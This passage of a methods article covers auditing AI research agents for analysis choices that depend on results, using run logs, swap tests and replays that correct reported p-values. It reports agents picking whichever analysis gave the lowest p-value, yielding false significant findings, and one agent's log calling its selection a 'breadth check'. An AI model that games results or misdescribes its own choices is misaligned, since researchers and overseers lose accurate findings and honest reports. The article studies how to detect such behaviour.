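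The held-out data cover only 36 quarters, and neither successful search beat the simple average by a statistically significant margin (one-sided p = 0.177 and 0.127). The language model's training data may also have included information about how the euro-area economy developed after 2016. Shin therefore calls the holdout "a guardrail rather than proof", and says that the procedure constrains the search but does not replace formal inference. The paper's reporting of all three searches also matters, because reporting only the one that did best on the held-out data would have made the holdout part of the search.

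The tutoring team can't create a holdout now, because the agent has seen all 400 pupils' scores. If the full trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, a holdout of 100 pupils set aside at the start would have had only a 29 per cent chance. A new trial is better, but it should be larger than the first. Even if the true effect among regular attenders equals the estimate that gave p = 0.03, a trial of the same size would have only a 58 per cent chance of reaching significance. The team would need about two-thirds more pupils to raise that to 80 per cent, and more still if selection has exaggerated the estimate.

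### Using a holdout more than once

A holdout set normally works only once, because an agent that sees its score on the holdout can adjust the analysis to improve that score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm that allows repeated use. The analyst works freely on a training set and sends questions about the holdout to the algorithm. If the two sets give similar answers, the algorithm returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout. If the answers differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more answers.

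The noise limits how much the answers can depend on any one record, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues bound this dependence by 2*B*/(σ*n*), where *B* is the budget, σ the noise rate and *n* the number of records in the holdout. With a budget of one and 100 pupils, keeping the bound at 0.1 requires a σ of 0.2, or 20 points on a test marked out of 100. Noise that large would hide a tutoring effect of 3 points. With 100,000 records, σ could be as low as 0.02 points. The method therefore suits large administrative datasets better than a school trial.

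The reusable holdout has another limit. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of false hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of its size. Doubling the holdout allows about four times as many, but an agent that runs thousands of analyses could still reach that limit. The paper proposes an alternative that returns only yes or no, which gives the analyst less information.

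### When the next model supplies the new data

When a language model produces the measurements, for example by marking essays, the team can get new measurements without new pupils. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers settle the prompt and analysis on current models, then preregister them with a rule for which future models are eligible. The researchers would run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they couldn't have tuned the prompt to that model.

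They tested this on two tasks with no real effect, using 20 models and 11 prompt configurations. A configuration that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next model in 73.9 per cent of cases on one task and 72.7 per cent on the other. In a preregistered test on a newly released model, 6 of 7 false effects disappeared.

About a quarter of the false effects in the main test survived, so this is a weaker safeguard than new participants. It also protects only against tuning the measuring instrument. If the tutored pupils wrote better essays by chance, the next model would find the same difference.

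### A new analysis instead of a revised one

A surprising result can be a good reason to change direction. In Brain Researcher, Chen and colleagues write that evidence may influence which analysis comes next, but "it cannot alter the analysis already under evaluation." They call the next analysis a successor analysis, and the researcher fixes its new question, data and decision rule before anyone scores the new data.

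In one case, the system studied how an AI model that predicts brain activity represents different sounds. It screened pairs of sound categories and found that the contrast between tools and voices changed most across the model's layers, but the change was inconsistent between sound collections. The researcher approved a steadier contrast, between speech and tools, and fixed the prediction before testing new recordings. The prediction held in 11 of 12 comparisons across three new sets of sounds. It also held in three of four previously unused sound collections, but Chen and colleagues report that the corrected test there was inconclusive (p = 0.396).

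In another case, Brain Researcher evaluated 116 ways of predicting cognitive performance from brain scans, and the researcher then froze one. The frozen method did better than a reconstruction of the published method in all ten repeated tests, with a median correlation of 0.332 against 0.235. These tests used the same people as the search, so although freezing the method prevented further tuning, it couldn't remove the advantage the search had already given it.

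The tutoring team can apply the same rule by closing the current trial with p = 0.21 as its main result and writing the 80 per cent attendance cutoff into the plan for the next one. The lead researcher's answer to the full disclosure is then useful because it decides the main analysis of a trial whose results nobody knows.

### Labelling a finding exploratory

If no further test is possible, the team can still publish the p = 0.03 result as an exploratory finding. It has to make that status clear in the paper's claims as well as in the heading. The abstract, for example, shouldn't say that tutoring works for regular attenders.

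Fa and Culjak (2026) would apply the label much more widely. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, they argue that agents' findings in empirical science should count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. To show how easily agents can produce support for either side, they gave two agents the same health survey and told one to find a link between vitamin D and depression and the other to find no link. The first reported a significant link (p = 0.0006) and the second reported none (p = 0.855).

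The two results conflict less than these p-values suggest. The first agent gave its estimate per 10 units of vitamin D and the second per single unit. Per single unit, the first estimate is −0.0045, which lies inside the second agent's confidence interval of −0.0050 to 0.0060. The second analysis was therefore too imprecise to rule out the first one's effect, but the example still shows that an agent can get a desired verdict with defensible choices.

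Fa and Culjak's rule is also stricter than this problem requires, since it would demote an analysis that the team had fixed before seeing any results. They also suggest that the agent spend as much effort trying to refute a finding as it spent producing it, which is useful whether or not the team fixed the analysis in advance. In the tutoring trial, the agent could check whether the late sessions caused the absences. If they did, that would undermine the exclusion even if p were 0.001.

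### Errors found late

A coding error is different from a fork because one of the options is wrong. Suppose the agent gets p = 0.21 and then discovers that its script mixed up pupils with the same name and gave 12 of them the wrong scores. The lead researcher has nothing to decide, and the team should correct the script.

Checking code for errors only after an unwelcome result biases the analysis. Suppose a fifth of scripts contain an error, and that correcting it gives a result unrelated to the old one. If the team checks its code only after non-significant results, the false-positive rate is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.2 × 0.05), or about 6 per cent. If it checks every script, the rate is 5 per cent. Selective checking also leaves in place errors that happen to support the hypothesis.

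Chen and colleagues encountered an error of that kind in the schizophrenia study. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over and counted any comparison with p below 0.05 as support, even if the difference went in the wrong direction. Support for the hypothesis looked almost universal, and the automated review didn't catch the mistake. A person found it by reading the code and the outputs, and the corrected count was 12 of 24. A team that examined only disappointing results would probably have published the first version.

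The developers then added two permanent checks, one for the direction of the effect and one that warns when a general-purpose agent takes over. In a later trial on constructed cases, the review accepted none of 16 invalid analyses. With so few cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 19 per cent, and Chen and colleagues assembled the cases after they knew about the error.

A team can correct a late-found error without favouring one result as follows:

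1. The agent records the error, the time it found it, what prompted it to look, and which results it had already seen.
2. It corrects only that error, in an edit with no other changes, and tests the correction on made-up data with a known answer.
3. Someone who has not seen the corrected result reviews the edit.
4. The agent runs the script again with every other analysis choice unchanged.
5. The team looks for the same error in its other analyses, including those with favourable results.
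6. The paper gives the corrected result as the main one, along with the original result and the reason for the check.

Some corrections require a choice between defensible options. If the team can't work out which of the 12 pupils earned which score, it could drop those pupils or estimate their scores from earlier tests. Because the agent already knows the first result, the team can give this decision to a new agent and an approver who have seen no results, and let them work on a file with shuffled labels. If everyone qualified to decide has seen the comparison, the paper should report the results of both options.

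## Detecting outcome-dependent questions from logs and reruns

An auditor can check an agent's disclosure against the run log, the time-stamped record of what the agent computed, read, wrote and asked. The finished paper is much less useful for this check. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured the difference on a related problem, post-hoc selection, in which an AI system tries several methods on the test data and reports only the best. A language model audited 200 research projects by two systems that carry out machine-learning studies from idea to paper. Half of the projects had the problem.

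| What the auditing model read | Correct verdicts | Flagged among projects with the problem | Flagged among projects without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | 53.5% | 32% | 25% |
| The paper, the logs and the code | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

The auditing model did little better than chance when it had only the paper. Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for the improvement from adding logs and code on each of the four problems they tested, but the published accuracies don't seem to support p-values that low. For post-hoc selection, the model gave 107 correct verdicts out of 200 with the paper alone and 140 out of 200 with logs and code. That difference gives a p-value of about 0.001, which is still strong evidence that logs and code help.

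Even with the logs, the model raised many false alarms. If one project in ten had the problem, only about one in five flagged projects would have it. An auditor can do better by using the log to answer narrower questions, starting with those that take the least effort.

### Was a result known when the agent asked?

A script can run the first test in seconds. It finds each question in the log and searches the earlier entries for any result that could favour one of the options. In the tutoring trial, it might find these entries:

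| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10.02 | The agent reads the attendance records |
| 10.14 | The agent compares the scores of all 400 pupils (p = 0.21) |
| 10.31 | The agent compares the scores of 320 pupils (p = 0.03) |
| 10.36 | The agent asks the lead researcher about attendance |

The script must search for more than p-values, because group averages, a plot of scores by group or a comparison of end-of-term grades can also reveal which option is favourable. The safest approach is to find when the agent first opened the outcome file. If the agent asked its question before then and had no other source for the scores, the question can't have depended on them, and the auditor doesn't need to check further.

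A question that fails this test may still not depend on the results, since the agent may ask about attendance in every trial, but do so late. Most agents will also fail the test unless the team has blocked their access to the outcomes. In one experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents analysed survey data on restaurants, and 97.9 per cent ran an analysis before they wrote any script. The auditor therefore has to find out whether the results influenced the question.

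### Does the agent ask more often after an unfavourable result?

For the second test, the auditor needs every fork at which the agent had run its default option, including those where it asked nobody. Suppose the logs of many projects by one agent contain 200 such forks:

| Result of the default option | Forks | Agent asked | Agent didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 60 | 36 (60%) | 24 |
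| Favourable | 140 | 14 (10%) | 126 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap this large if the agent's 50 questions had fallen on the 200 forks at random. About 15 of them would then fall on forks with an unfavourable default. The probability that exactly *k* do is

C(60, *k*) × C(140, 50 − *k*) / C(200, 50),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding up the probabilities for 36 and above gives about 6 × 10⁻¹³, so chance is not a credible explanation.

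The calculation treats the forks as independent, but forks in the same project often share data and a result. The auditor should use one fork per project or a test that keeps each project's forks together.

A tiny p-value also doesn't show that the results caused the questions, because forks with unfavourable defaults may be harder to decide. A trial with 80 absentees gives an agent more reason to ask about attendance than a trial with four, and the absentees may also dilute the programme's effect, which makes the default less likely to reach significance. An agent that ignored the results and asked only about serious attendance problems would then still ask more often when the results were disappointing.

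To separate the two explanations, someone who hasn't seen the results can rate each fork as hard or easy. The same 200 forks could then split in either of these ways:

| Explanation | Forks | Asked after an unfavourable default | Asked after a favourable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Hard | 36 of 54 (67%) | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Difficulty | Easy | 0 of 6 | 0 of 119 |
| Results | Hard | 22 of 30 (73%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
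| Results | Easy | 14 of 30 (47%) | 4 of 70 (6%) |

Difficulty alone can explain a large gap in how often the agent asks only if hard forks are much more common after unfavourable results. The agent asked six times as often after unfavourable results, so hard forks would have to be at least six times as common among those cases. In the first split, hard forks make up 90 per cent of the forks with an unfavourable default and 15 per cent of the others.

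With several hundred forks, an auditor could instead compare how often the agent asks questions when the default gives a p-value just above 0.05 and when it gives one just below. A fork with p = 0.06 should be about as hard to decide as one with p = 0.04, so difficulty probably wouldn't explain a sudden jump in questions at the threshold.

### Do recommendations follow the favourable option?

An agent can ask at the same rate whatever the result and still steer the answer. The third test therefore compares how often the agent recommends the alternative when it is favourable and when it isn't. Suppose the agent had run the alternative before each of the 36 questions that followed an unfavourable default. It recommended the alternative in 18 of the 20 cases where the alternative was favourable and in 6 of the 16 where it wasn't. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.001.

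Counting only how often the agent recommended the favourable option would be a mistake, because an agent that always recommends dropping absentees will often recommend the favourable option by coincidence. Such an agent will recommend dropping them just as often when that hurts the finding.

Gunsilius and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with nearly 3,000 runs of OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna on parts of the restaurant data. The agents consulted nobody, so the researchers examined their choices rather than their questions. They reran each agent's final analysis with the other common measures of employment, and with and without an adjustment for restaurant chain, and noted which option gave the lowest p-value. The agents chose an option at least twice, and up to 12.6 times, as often when it gave the lowest p-value as when it did not. They also had a default measure, which leaves out managers,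 and used it 39 per cent of the time even when another measure gave a lower p-value.

Two other AI models reviewed these analyses and passed 99.5 per cent of them as methodologically sound, so reviewing each analysis on its own would not have revealed the pattern.

An auditor can also test the wording of the agent's questions by removing all the numbers and asking a reader who hasn't seen the results to guess which option is favourable. The reader may guess correctly from general knowledge, for example because dropping absentees usually makes a programme look more effective, so a second reader should guess from a neutral version of the same questions. If the first reader does clearly better, the agent's wording contains a hint about the results. This test is a proposal that nobody seems to have tried on an agent's questions to an approver.

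### Swapping the results

The first three tests use the results the agent happened to get. In a swap test, the auditor decides which result the agent sees. The fork is therefore equally hard in both versions, so difficulty can't explain a difference between them.

Luo and colleagues used this design to examine how the two research systems choose which experiment to report. They collected 20 projects and took five candidate experiments from each, which ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and left everything else unchanged. A system that chose by the training and validation results should have made the same choice both times. Each percentage below comes from 200 trials.

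| Candidate the system selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The test scores clearly influenced both systems. Some of the change may be reasonable, since a model that does well on validation data but badly on test data could contain an error. A swap test should not create a pattern that looks suspicious in itself.

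For the tutoring agent, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. She restores the agent's files and conversation to their state before the first comparison of scores.
2. She shuffles the labels "tutored" and "not tutored" about 2,000 times and runs both comparisons on every copy.
3. She keeps about 20 copies in which only the full comparison shows a significant benefit, and about 20 in which only the restricted comparison does.
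4. She gives each copy to a fresh run of the agent and records whether it asks about attendance, what it recommends and which reasons it gives.

With a correlation of 0.89 between the two comparisons, 2,000 shuffles should produce about 21 copies of each kind. If the agent asked in 14 of 20 runs when the full comparison failed and in 3 of 20 when it succeeded, Fisher's test would give p = 0.001. This time the auditor could attribute the difference to the results.

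Editing the two p-values in the conversation and letting the agent continue takes less work, but an agent that reruns its code will find that the values don't match.

Sometimes the agent's own beliefs, rather than the team's hopes, determine which result counts as favourable. The auditor can test for this by keeping the numbers and changing the label, as Yang did with vaccination and alcohol. Yang ran each agent five times on each of ten versions of a dataset under every label, which guards against mistaking one odd dataset or run for a consistent pattern.

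### Replaying the whole analysis

A swap test can show that results influence an agent's questions, but it doesn't say what to do with a reported p-value of 0.03. Gunsilius and colleagues developed a method that estimates how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result and corrects the p-value accordingly. It is a replay method, which means that it runs the same agent again from the start on altered data to see whether its choices change. It has these steps:

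1. The agent analyses the full data once, describes its statistical model and null hypothesis, and saves the final analysis as a program.
2. The researchers draw many subsamples from the data, without repeating any observation.
3. They run the saved program on every subsample. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is no higher than the one the agent originally reported.
4. They reset the agent and run it with the original prompt on some of the favourable subsamples and some of the others.
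5. Each new run commits to its own analysis before it, or a separate reviewing model, judges whether that analysis matches the original.
6. The researchers compare how often the original analysis recurs in the two sets of subsamples.

If the agent picks the analysis equally often on favourable and unfavourable subsamples, its choice doesn't depend on the p-value. If it picks the analysis mostly on favourable ones, the reported p-value is too low.

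The subsamples have to look like ordinary datasets. In early tests, agents noticed that the codebook's sample size didn't match the data and spent part of their time trying to reconcile the two, so Gunsilius and colleagues corrected the codebook. They also avoided the bootstrap, a resampling method that draws some observations more than once, because an agent might react to the duplicates.

### The corrected p-value

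Let *p* be the reported p-value, *r*<sub>1</sub> the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent selects the original analysis again, and *r*<sub>0</sub> the share of other subsamples on which it does. The corrected p-value is

*p* × *r*<sub>1</sub> / (*p* × *r*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *r*<sub>0</sub>).

Suppose *p* is 0.03, *r*<sub>1</sub> is 0.6 and *r*<sub>0</sub> is 0.3. Among 1,000 datasets with no real effect, 30 would give this analysis a p-value of 0.03 or lower, and the agent would select the analysis in 18 of those. The agent would also select it in 291 of the other 970. It would therefore report this analysis 309 times, and 5.8 per cent of those reports (18 of 309) would have a p-value of 0.03 or lower. The corrected p-value is 0.058, which is no longer significant.

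Gunsilius and colleagues call the ratio of the corrected to the reported p-value the selection multiplier. It equals the agent's rate of selecting the analysis when the result is favourable, divided by its overall selection rate. Here it is 0.6/0.309, or 1.94. If the agent selected the analysis equally often on favourable and other subsamples, the multiplier would be 1 and the p-value would stay at 0.03. If it never selected the analysis on the other subsamples, the corrected p-value would be 1.

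The replay method doesn't need a list of everything the agent tried, which matters because such lists vary with the data. On the restaurant data, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and corrected its own p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay method gave a p-value of 0.053. In replays on parts of the data, GPT-6.1-Sol's count ranged from 6 to 194.

### What the correction assumes

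The correction is valid in large samples under several conditions:

- The researcher writes the prompt without regard to the data and doesn't revise it during the analysis.
- The sampled units, such as pupils or countries, are independent of one another. This excludes time series and spatial data.
- The saved program computes the p-value correctly, and that p-value would be valid if the team had fixed the analysis in advance.
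- The agent describes its analysis truthfully, and the comparison of two descriptions gives the right answer.
- The agent selects the analysis often enough for it to recur in replays. A request to find something interesting may produce a different analysis every time.
- The selection multiplier on subsamples is at least as large as on the full data.

The last condition can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose tutoring improves attendance but not scores, and an agent reports whichever result looks more striking. In the full data, the effect on attendance is three standard errors, so the agent reports scores only if they look even stronger. In a subsample one-tenth the size, the same effect is about one standard error, so the agent reports unremarkable scores more often. The replays therefore understate how selective the agent was with the full data, and running more of them would only estimate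 the wrong multiplier more precisely.

This problem is worse in small studies. A tenth of the tutoring trial is 40 pupils, about eight of them absentees, and an agent may not ask about the absentees because there are so few.

### Simulations with no real effect

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the method on an invented employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured twice. In the prompt, they asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged it to compare outcomes and groups of participants.

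| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) |

All of these findings were false. The prompt invited selection, so the rates don't show what agents do when a team gives them a fixed question. But the prompt didn't ask for significant results, and a researcher could easily write a similar one.

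The researchers then applied the correction to GPT-6-Luna's reports and to two other tests. In one, a simple rule usually picked the smallest of six p-values. In the other, the agent analysed data from three published studies with placebo treatments, which the researchers created by shuffling the real treatment in two studies and inventing one for the third. They counted a corrected finding as significant only if the upper limit of its confidence interval was below 0.05.

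| Test | Datasets | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 400 | 22% (from their formula) | 4.2% |
| Invented programme | 99 | 98% | 5.1% |
| Published studies with a placebo treatment | 102 | 97% | 5.9% |

The correction brought all three rates close to 5 per cent, but it was often imprecise. For the invented programme, the agent returned to its original analysis in 10 per cent of replays on favourable subsamples and 0.3 per cent of the others. In 19 of the 99 cases, no replay matched the original, so the method gave no estimate and the researchers counted the finding as not significant. Where at least one favourable replay matched, the confidence interval for the corrected p-value was 0.71 wide on average. The method can thus reveal heavy selection while leaving the correct p-value very uncertain.

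The corrected test also misses real effects more often than a test fixed in advance. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the fixed test detected the effect in 79 per cent of datasets, and the corrected test found a significant result in 49 per cent. With a rise of 9.6 points, the figures were 99 and 88 per cent. A team that can settle its analysis before seeing the results therefore gets more power and needs no replays.

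### Immigration and the minimum wage

In the first of two applications to published data, GPT-6-Luna analysed surveys from 46 countries for an imaginary team that favours immigration, with instructions to "lead with the most compelling finding". It reported that support for helping the unemployed was 4.6 points lower (on a 100-point scale) where the immigrant share of the population was 10 percentage points higher. The second application used the restaurant data, which Card and Krueger collected for a 1994 study of New Jersey's minimum wage. The agent reported that the higher minimum wage had added about three employees per restaurant.

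| | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Reported p-value | 0.0123 | 0.0252 |
| Reselected on favourable subsamples | 79 of 500 (15.8%) | 143 of 1,135 (12.6%) |
| Reselected on other subsamples | 32 of 500 (6.4%) | 133 of 1,850 (7.2%) |
| Selection multiplier | 2.42 | 1.72 |
| Corrected p-value | 0.0299 | 0.0433 |
| Upper limit of the corrected p-value | Below 0.05 | 0.052 |

The immigration finding remained significant after correction, so evidence of selection doesn't always overturn a result. The minimum-wage finding became borderline.

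In the immigration case, the agent ran the same regression for six kinds of welfare support and chose unemployment because it had the clearest negative estimate. In its log, the agent nevertheless described the other regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". An auditor shouldn't treat such a statement as evidence of what the agent would have done with other data.

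Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently on the restaurant data. It chose the same analysis again in about 90 per cent of replays whether or not the subsample was favourable, which gives a multiplier of 1.00. In 97 per cent of replays, it did not lead with the most statistically compelling finding. But it reported significant findings in 74 of 100 datasets about the invented programme, so good behaviour on one task doesn't show that an agent will behave well on another.

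### When a human has answered

The method doesn't cover outcome-dependent sign-off because it assumes that the prompt is independent of the data. Gunsilius and colleagues explicitly exclude a researcher's feedback on interim results, and the lead researcher's approval in the tutoring trial was such feedback.

If an auditor left the human's answer out of the prompt, the replayed agents would ask their question and get no reply. She might therefore add the answer, but then every replay would begin with the instruction to exclude pupils with low attendance and would follow it. The reselection rates would both be 100 per cent, the multiplier would be 1, and the audit would wrongly confirm p = 0.03.

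One possible extension is to replay the agent with a stated approval rule in place of the researcher. Suppose the agent asks to exclude the absentees on 80 per cent of favourable subsamples and 20 per cent of the others, and that the rule approves half of all requests at random. The team would then use the exclusion on 40 and 10 per cent of subsamples, and a reported p-value of 0.03 would become

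0.03 × 0.4 / (0.03 × 0.4 + 0.97 × 0.1) = 0.11.

The answer would be the same if the rule approved 90 per cent of requests, because the approval rate appears in every term and cancels out. The auditor therefore wouldn't need to know the researcher's approval rate to calculate this correction, as long as that rate doesn't depend on the results. But if the agent argues more persuasively after a disappointing result, the researcher's approval rate will differ between the two sets of subsamples, and the true correction will be larger or smaller.

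To measure that difference, the auditor could have a second AI model play the approver and check its answers against the researcher's past decisions, or she could show people a sample of the replayed questions. Forty questions at five minutes each would take a person more than three hours. The lead researcher would be a poor choice to answer them, because she has already answered the original question and may want to be consistent.

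A more modest extension would stop each replay at the agent's first question and compare only how often it asks. That would show whether the question depended on the results but would not give a corrected p-value. All of these extensions are untested. A rule written before anyone saw the data would fit the method's assumptions better than one reconstructed afterwards, because the reconstruction could depend on the results.

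### What these tests can miss

A log contains only what someone recorded, so it may not show that the lead researcher opened the scores in a spreadsheet, or that the agent learned the result from a note left by an earlier session. The model may also make some comparisons in its private reasoning, which some model makers release only as a summary. Luo and colleagues warn that their methods may not detect misuse that never shows up in the logs. Access records for the outcome file help because they show who opened it, even if nobody wrote down why.

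An agent that recognises the data may not react to altered results as it would to new ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned Card and Krueger in 18.7 per cent of its replays. After the researchers disguised the names, dates and scales, it still did so in 10.6 per cent, and the selection multiplier hardly changed. For the three studies with a placebo treatment, they removed identifying details, searched the logs of 24,542 sessions for the studies' authors and titles, and found none. An auditor can run the same search on her own replays.

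A single project usually has too few forks for the asking-rate test. If an agent asked at three of four forks with an unfavourable default and at one of six with a favourable one, the gap would be wider than in the example of 200 forks, but Fisher's test would give p = 0.19. The auditor therefore has to combine projects, which should all use the same version of the agent because behaviour can differ between models. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' persona experiment on immigration, 22 of 37 agents found a significant effect in the direction of their assigned belief with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none did with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.

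Full replays are also expensive. Gunsilius and colleagues used up to 640 replays for each analysis of the invented programme and 3,000 for the minimum-wage finding. If each replay cost $1.68, as a run of 100 analyses did in the original immigration experiment, these would cost about $1,100 and $5,000. A swap test with 40 runs would cost about $67. A laboratory could therefore run the log tests on every project, use swap tests on recurring forks, and save full replays for findings behind costly decisions.

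### The minimum log

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of any research produced by AI systems. To support the tests described here, the log needs the following entries:

| Entry | Test that needs it |
|---|---|
| The time of every access to the outcomes, by agents and people | Timing |
| Every command and its full output, including failed and abandoned analyses | Timing, recommendations |
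| Every fork the agent settled, with its default option and whether it asked | Asking rate |
| The full text of each question, the options, the recommendation and everything the approver saw | Recommendations, wording |
| The approver's answer and its time | Recommendations, replay with an approval rule |
| A copy of the agent's files and conversation before it first compared outcomes and before each question | Swap |
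| The original prompt, the model version, its tools and settings, and any notes it kept from earlier sessions | Swap, full replay |
| The final analysis as a program that runs on new data without repeating the search | Full replay |

Software that the agent can't edit should write the log, and the team can publish a hash of the log each day to expose later edits.
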